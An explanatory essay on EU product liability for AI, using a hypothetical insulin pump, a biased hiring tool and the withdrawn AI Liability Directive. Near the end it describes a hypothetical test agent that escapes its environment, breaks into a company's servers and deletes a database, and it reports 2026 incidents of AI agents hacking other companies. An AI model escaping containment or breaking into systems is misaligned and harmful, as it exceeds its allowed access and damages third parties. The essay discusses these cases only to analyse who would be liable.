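In a chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on the Directive, Martin Ebers considers whether the Directive prepares the way for "follow-on" claims in AI law. The term comes from competition law, where victims of a cartel sue after an authority has established the infringement. In AI law, a regulator would find that the pump company had breached the AI Act, and injured users would rely on that finding in court.

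In competition law, a Commission decision binds national courts, but the 2024 Directive gives a safety regulator's finding no such force. Under recital 34, a recall or similar intervention should count when a court assesses whether a product is defective, but should not by itself create a presumption of defect. Marta could use the regulator's findings as evidence, but she would still have to demonstrate the breach.

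The two laws also allocate responsibility differently. In the introduction to the same book, Clemens Danda notes that the AI Act can transfer responsibility from the original provider to a later one that changes a system's intended purpose. Danda warns that a manufacturer might limit its liability by defining that purpose narrowly. Article 7 of the 2024 Directive offers some protection against this because it also takes account of reasonably foreseeable use. If the pump's manual excluded people who exercise in the evening, a court could still expect the pump to be safe for them.

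For now, the high-risk rules are of little use to claimants. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A developer cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply, so Marta could not base a presumption on the AI Act's logging rule after an accident in 2027.

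She could still rely on other safety law, including the EU's medical devices regulation. Claimants harmed by AI products covered by fewer specific rules will have more difficulty. Until the high-risk duties begin, they will depend more on the complexity presumption.

### The dispute over disclosure and trade secrets

German business groups have objected most strongly to the disclosure of evidence. Bitkom warns that the rules on evidence could in effect reverse the burden of proof. It wants courts to order disclosure only if the claimant shows a specific, substantiated need, and says a mere probability should not be enough. DIHK, the umbrella body for Germany's chambers of commerce, argues in its comments, *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that disclosure conflicts with basic principles of German civil procedure. It also fears that a competitor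 could hide behind a claimant to obtain design drawings and test data.

Wagner considers such general objections too late. The EU made the decision when it adopted Article 9, and Germany has to transpose the Directive as it stands. Bitkom's stricter test also seems hard to reconcile with Article 9, which requires only facts and evidence that make the claim plausible. If Marta had to show more than a probability to obtain the log, she would have to prove more at the start of the case than the complexity presumption requires at the end.

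The claimant must always show something first, so Bitkom's warning about the burden of proof overstates the law. The warning is more justified in practice for opaque AI systems, because a developer may find the presumption very hard to rebut. If a company does not fully disclose, the court presumes a defect, but the company can still rebut that presumption or contest causation. DIHK therefore also goes too far when it writes that such a company loses the case.

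On trade secrets, Wagner largely agrees with the critics. The German bill lets a court classify information as confidential and restrict access to it, but at least one person from each side must be able to see it. Anyone who misuses it risks a fine of up to EUR 100,000 or up to six months' detention. DIHK objects that many secrets are worth more than the fine. It proposes an Austrian-style procedure in which a court-appointed expert examines the secret material and gives the court a summary without the confidential details. Wagner also calls for in camera proceedings, in which only the court and neutral persons see the evidence. He argues that the EU's trade secrets directive does not prevent this, because its rule that each party must have access applies only to lawsuits about the secrets themselves.

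In Marta's case, a neutral expert might examine the model's code and training data while her own expert saw only the summary. Wagner accepts that this restricts the claimant's right to be heard, but considers it a way to enforce the claim while respecting the defendant's interests. However, if Marta's expert cannot examine the model, the developer will find it harder to deny that she faces excessive difficulties in proving her case.

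### Expected effects on developers

The Directive does not yet apply, so nobody has measured how it changes developers' behaviour. The Commission must publish its first evaluation by 9 December 2030, which must include the costs and benefits of transposition and the availability of product liability insurance. Until then, claims about the Directive's effects are either forecasts, mostly from organisations with an interest in the outcome, or inferences from the incentives in the text.

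DIHK expects companies to document development and testing much more thoroughly. It is concerned that a failed test could count against a company that has not also recorded what it changed afterwards. The forecast is plausible, because a developer needs those records to rebut a presumption. If the pump company had seen an overdose in a simulation, corrected the model and repeated the test, it would want to show the full record, because the first result alone would help Marta. Companies also have reason to keep detailed logs where no law requires them, since a log can show that the sensor was at fault.

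Contracts will matter mainly between companies. Article 15 prevents a developer from excluding or limiting its liability to an injured person, so the pump's terms of use cannot defeat Marta's claim. The pump company and its model supplier can still agree on who ultimately pays. The Directive expressly allows a company to waive its right to recover compensation from a micro or small software supplier. The German bill omits this rule because parties are already free to agree to such a waiver. Both DIHK and Wagner want the law to confirm this, since courts can strike down unfair standard terms.

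Bargaining power may decide who pays. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The same problem could arise under the Directive, which the committee was not examining. DIHK says that when small German manufacturers use foreign software, customers will sue the local firm first. That firm may then struggle to recover the money abroad, particularly in the United States, where DIHK reports that courts have mostly rejected product liability for software.

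Bitkom predicts higher insurance premiums, and therefore higher prices, because member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's liability. DIHK also expects higher prices, but neither gives a figure. Wagner is more concerned about defendants without enough cover. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its authorised representative in the EU can be liable, and some representatives act for many companies but reportedly have little money. Wagner suggests requiring them to carry insurance.

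The effect on release decisions is the hardest to predict. Foreign companies face the same liability rules when they sell in the EU, which casts doubt on DIHK's fear that these rules will make Germany a less attractive location for business. DIHK has a stronger argument on closed proceedings, which it says France and Austria already allow. A developer that remains responsible for later defects has reason to test an update on a small group before sending it to everyone, and to fix problems quickly. Article 7(3) supports quick fixes by providing that a better version does not in itself make the previous one defective.

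### A similar proposal in the United Kingdom

On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on a comparable reform. The Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes extending no-fault liability to software and AI systems. The provisional proposals also include a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The Commission found few reported cases under the current act, but those suggest that claimants can have significant difficulty proving both defect and causation, particularly in complex technical cases.

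The proposal appears narrower than Article 10 in one respect, because the list of key proposals includes a presumption of defect but not one of causation. If Marta lived in London, she might be able to rely on a presumption that the pump was defective but still have to prove that the run had not caused her seizure. "Exceptional" may also be a stricter condition than "excessive". Article 10 has no equivalent of the risk-sharing mechanism, since a claimant who succeeds under it can recover in full.

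Developers would keep the existing defences, adapted for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament in late 2027.

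## Harms the presumptions do not cover, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Article 10 lets a court presume a defect or a causal link, but the claimant must still prove the damage. It must also be a kind of damage that the 2024 Directive compensates. Many harms that people associate with AI do not qualify.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the 2024 Directive. A company cannot claim for its own losses, although an insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim. Article 6 limits claims to these kinds of damage:

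- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

The Directive removes the EUR 500 threshold for property damage. Article 6 also covers financial losses that result from injury, property damage or lost data, so Marta can claim the wages she lost because of her broken collarbone. If the pump had merely stopped working and she had lost a day's pay while collecting a new one, she would have no claim under the Directive. That would be pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from any of those harms. Under recital 24, pure economic loss, discrimination and privacy infringements do not by themselves create liability under the Directive, though other laws may provide compensation for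 them.

Psychological harm is covered only if it is medically certified, affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. If Marta developed post-traumatic stress disorder after her seizure, she could claim for it. A few weeks of worry about the pump would probably not be enough, even in a country whose general law of damages is more generous.

The limits on property and data produce odd results. If a faulty update destroys a laptop that a freelance translator uses both for work and privately, the translator can claim for the laptop but not for the translations stored on it. Recital 22 gives the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason for the stricter rule on data. Wagner calls the rule on property absurd, because the owner of a private car damaged in an accident caused by a defective product can rely on the Directive, while the owner of a delivery van cannot. Member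 states probably cannot correct this, since the Court of Justice struck down a similar French extension of the 1985 Directive. Wagner supports the limit on data, however, because without it a manufacturer whose product let in malware could owe compensation for the lost data of every business that used the product.

### When a chatbot gives harmful advice

If someone asks a general-purpose chatbot how much insulin to take after a run, follows its answer and collapses, they have suffered a personal injury. But they may have no claim under the Directive, because information is not a product under recital 13.

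The Court of Justice had taken the same position in *Krone* (2021), which concerned harmful advice in a newspaper. As Mantrov explains in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, the Court held that harmful content does not make the newspaper a defective product. The Court relied on the distinction between products and services, and Wagner accepts that this reasoning is weaker now that the 2024 Directive covers some digital services. But recital 13 preserves the result, so in Wagner's view even grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot does not lead to product liability. Wagner also thinks this is good policy, because cases about harmful content often require a court to weigh freedom of information against a person's right to protection, and the concept of a defect is poorly suited to that.

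The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) sets out in detail the opposing view that the chatbot itself is the product. Recital 13 also counts AI systems as products. The Institute, an independent body that works on European law reform, would therefore exempt only information that someone has entered and the system merely displays.

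Its example is a recipe for a horseradish poultice. If a social media user mistypes the application time as eight hours instead of eight minutes and the platform's AI shows the post unchanged, the exemption applies. If the AI writes its own recipe from several sources and gives the time as eight hours, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. The Institute also considers the platform liable if the AI had several correct recipes available but showed only the wrong one because of a training error.

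A chatbot company could also argue that it provides a service, which the Directive does not cover as such. The Institute's answer depends on whether the company or the customer is using the software. Marta chooses the chatbot, decides when to use it, types the question and is the first to judge the answer, so she is more like someone driving their own car than a taxi passenger. On that test, the chatbot is a product. The Institute calls this test tentative until the Court of Justice rules.

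The Institute's reading of recital 13 seems better than Wagner's. The recital's examples of information are media files, e-books and source code, which all exist before anyone opens them, while a chatbot composes its answer on request. Wagner's reading could also exclude too much. An app that examines a photo of a mole and tells the user not to worry supplies only information, but it would be strange if a law on defective software did not apply to it. Wagner's position is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. Many answers combine quotation with the chatbot's own text, so courts may find the Institute's distinction hard to apply.

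The information exemption is also less likely to protect a model that is part of another product. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Bertuzzi (2024) expects AI companies to invoke *Krone*, but points out that the case did not involve a component. A model inside a larger product might count as a related service, like the live traffic data in a navigation system.

Even if the chatbot is a product, Marta must still prove a defect and a causal link. A national court would have to decide what level of safety the public is entitled to expect from a chatbot's medical advice. The company would argue that she caused the injury herself by choosing to follow the advice. The complexity presumption might help her, but Christiane Wendehorst, who co-wrote the Institute's paper, told Bertuzzi that it was a "loose cannon" because nobody could easily predict how national courts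 would apply it.

### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The European Commission intended a second law, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), to cover much of what product liability leaves out. It dealt with fault-based liability, in which the claimant must prove wrongful conduct such as negligence. The directive would have made it easier for claimants to prove their case, but it would not have created any new right to compensation. National law would still have defined fault and determined which harms qualified for compensation.

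The AI Liability Directive's disclosure rule would have applied only to AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. A court could have ordered the system's developer, or a business that used the system, to disclose evidence. An injured person could have asked for an order even before suing, if the claim was plausible and the company had refused to provide the evidence when asked directly. During a lawsuit, the court could have ordered disclosure from such a company even if the claimant was not suing it, once the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. If a defendant defied the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty of care to which the evidence related.

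The presumption of causation addressed a problem specific to AI. A claimant might be able to prove that a developer used poor training data and that the model's output caused harm, but not that the poor data led to that output. Article 4 would have required the court to presume this link if:

- the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output
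- the output had caused the damage

The proposal gives the example of a rule that confines an AI system to a certain area. If someone runs the system outside that area and an accident happens there, the breach probably influenced what the system did, but a failure to register the system with an authority probably did not.

A claimant suing the developer of a high-risk system could have invoked the presumption only for breaches of certain AI Act duties, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The developer could also have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other AI systems, the presumption would have applied only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption in either case.

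| Point | 2024 Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Type of liability | No-fault | Fault-based |
| Who can claim | Natural persons | People, companies and public bodies |
| Harms covered | Those listed in Article 6 | Any for which national law provides compensation |
| Defendants | Manufacturers and some others in the supply chain | Anyone at fault, including businesses that use AI |
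| Disclosure | From the defendant, during the lawsuit | High-risk AI only, but also before the lawsuit and from third parties |
| What the complexity or causation rule presumes | The defect, its causal link to the damage, or both | The link between the defendant's fault and the AI output |
| What the claimant must still show | The damage, and that a defect or causal link is likely and excessively difficult to prove | The damage, the fault, that the fault was likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage |
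| National differences | Generally not allowed | Allowed if they favour claimants |

Article 10 helps claimants more with proof than the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have, because its presumptions can cover the entire causal link between a defect and the damage. But the AI Liability Directive would have covered more claimants, harms and defendants.

### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a retailer uses AI to screen job applications. The tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment history, which affects women more often than men. Sofia, who took two years off to care for a child, receives an automatic rejection.

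She has no claim under the 2024 Directive, because her lost salary is pure economic loss and discrimination alone is not enough. The tool may be as opaque as Marta's pump, but the complexity presumption is irrelevant without compensable damage.

The AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, so under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, Sofia could have asked a court to order the developer and the retailer to disclose evidence before she sued. If the training data did not meet the Act's quality standards, the court could have presumed that this failure led to her low score. She would still have had to prove that she lost the job because of the score and that national law allowed compensation for her loss.

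Her claim would have been weaker if a recruiter had looked at the score before rejecting her. Recital 15 of the proposal excluded damage caused by a human decision if the AI had only supplied information or advice. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone calls this a serious weakness because people may rely heavily on a system's assessment without checking it. Frattone suggests that courts could have narrowed the exclusion by drawing on the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores and holding that a human had not really made the assessment if the AI had substantially shaped it.

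Sofia can still sue the retailer under equality law. EU equality directives already shift the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. So she has lost less from the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive than the comparison implies, though she has no equivalent help against the developer.

### An AI agent that breaks into a company during testing

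Suppose an AI developer is testing an unreleased agent, a system that can carry out tasks on its own. The agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into the servers of a European logistics company and deletes the customer database.

The logistics company has no claim under the 2024 Directive, because it is not a natural person and the database is professional data. An individual whose family photos were on the same servers would have a better chance. But the developer could avoid liability by proving that it had neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity.

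It is unclear whether testing a product counts as putting it into service. In *Veedfald* (2001), a hospital prepared a fluid that another hospital under the same authority used to treat a patient. The Court of Justice held that the fluid had been put into circulation although nobody had sold it. The 2024 Directive likewise treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. This would help the individual if the developer was already using the agent to write its own software, but the purpose of a test is to find out whether the agent is ready for use. If the test took place entirely on servers outside the EU, the developer could also argue that it had not used the agent in the EU.

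The proposed AI Liability Directive had no such limits on claimants or data. But the logistics company can already sue under national law, normally that of the country where the damage occurred, even if the developer is based elsewhere. The proposal would only have helped it with proof, and not much in this case. The disclosure rule would have applied only if the agent was a high-risk system, which a general-purpose agent under test might not be. If it was not, the company would have had to prove without the rule's help that the developer was careless, for example by giving the agent internet access without proper safeguards. The court could then have presumed that this carelessness led to the break-in, but that is probably the easiest part of the case to prove.

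### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

Work on the proposal stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the Council an updated version. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the update gave more responsibility to companies that deploy AI. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member leading Parliament's work on the proposal, worried that it overlapped with the new product liability rules but saw enough loopholes to justify continuing. That September, a study for Parliament recommended replacing the proposal with a regulation on liability for all software, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

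On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. In its work programme, it gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and left open whether another proposal would follow, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU rules on AI at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

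Parliament was divided. Voss still planned to publish a draft report in June, but in May the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. The European Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and made it official on 6 October 2025 in its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025).

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had warned of the opposite, that businesses would face 27 different liability regimes without the directive. Virkkunen was partly right, because the proposal left fault to national law and let member states be more generous to claimants. But withdrawing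 it leaves those national differences in place, so concern about fragmentation is a better reason to strengthen the EU law than to abandon it.

Wagner agrees with the withdrawal and thinks national tort law is the proper way to protect personality rights such as privacy and reputation, including against AI. Civil society organisations objected to the withdrawal in an open letter to the Commission. Frattone accepts that the proposal had severe loopholes, but argues that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, because victims lose help with evidence, while businesses would have needed advice on each country's liability law either way.

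### The debate of October 2026

The issue returned after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. On 22 October, members of the European Parliament debated whether AI companies should be liable for harm caused by their models, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and urged the Commission to revive the directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody would hesitate to hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

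Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the recent amendments to the AI Act, answered that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI* that Virkkunen had taken the same position at a summit in Dublin the week before. But the centre-right is not entirely united. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that Voss was among the members who saw gaps in the law after the testing incidents.

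Kokalari's argument is reasonable about prevention, since parts of the AI Act do not yet apply and nobody knows how well they will work. But the Act gives no compensation to people or companies harmed by an AI system. Reviving the 2022 proposal would not achieve what van Sparrentak wants either, because the logistics company would still have to prove that the developer was careless. A law that made developers liable without fault for harm during testing would remove that obstacle, but it would go well beyond the withdrawn text.

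The Commission is using its powers under the AI Act. By late October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their AI agents, according to Stanciuc. The Act allows fines, but the companies whose systems the agents entered would have to seek compensation under national law.
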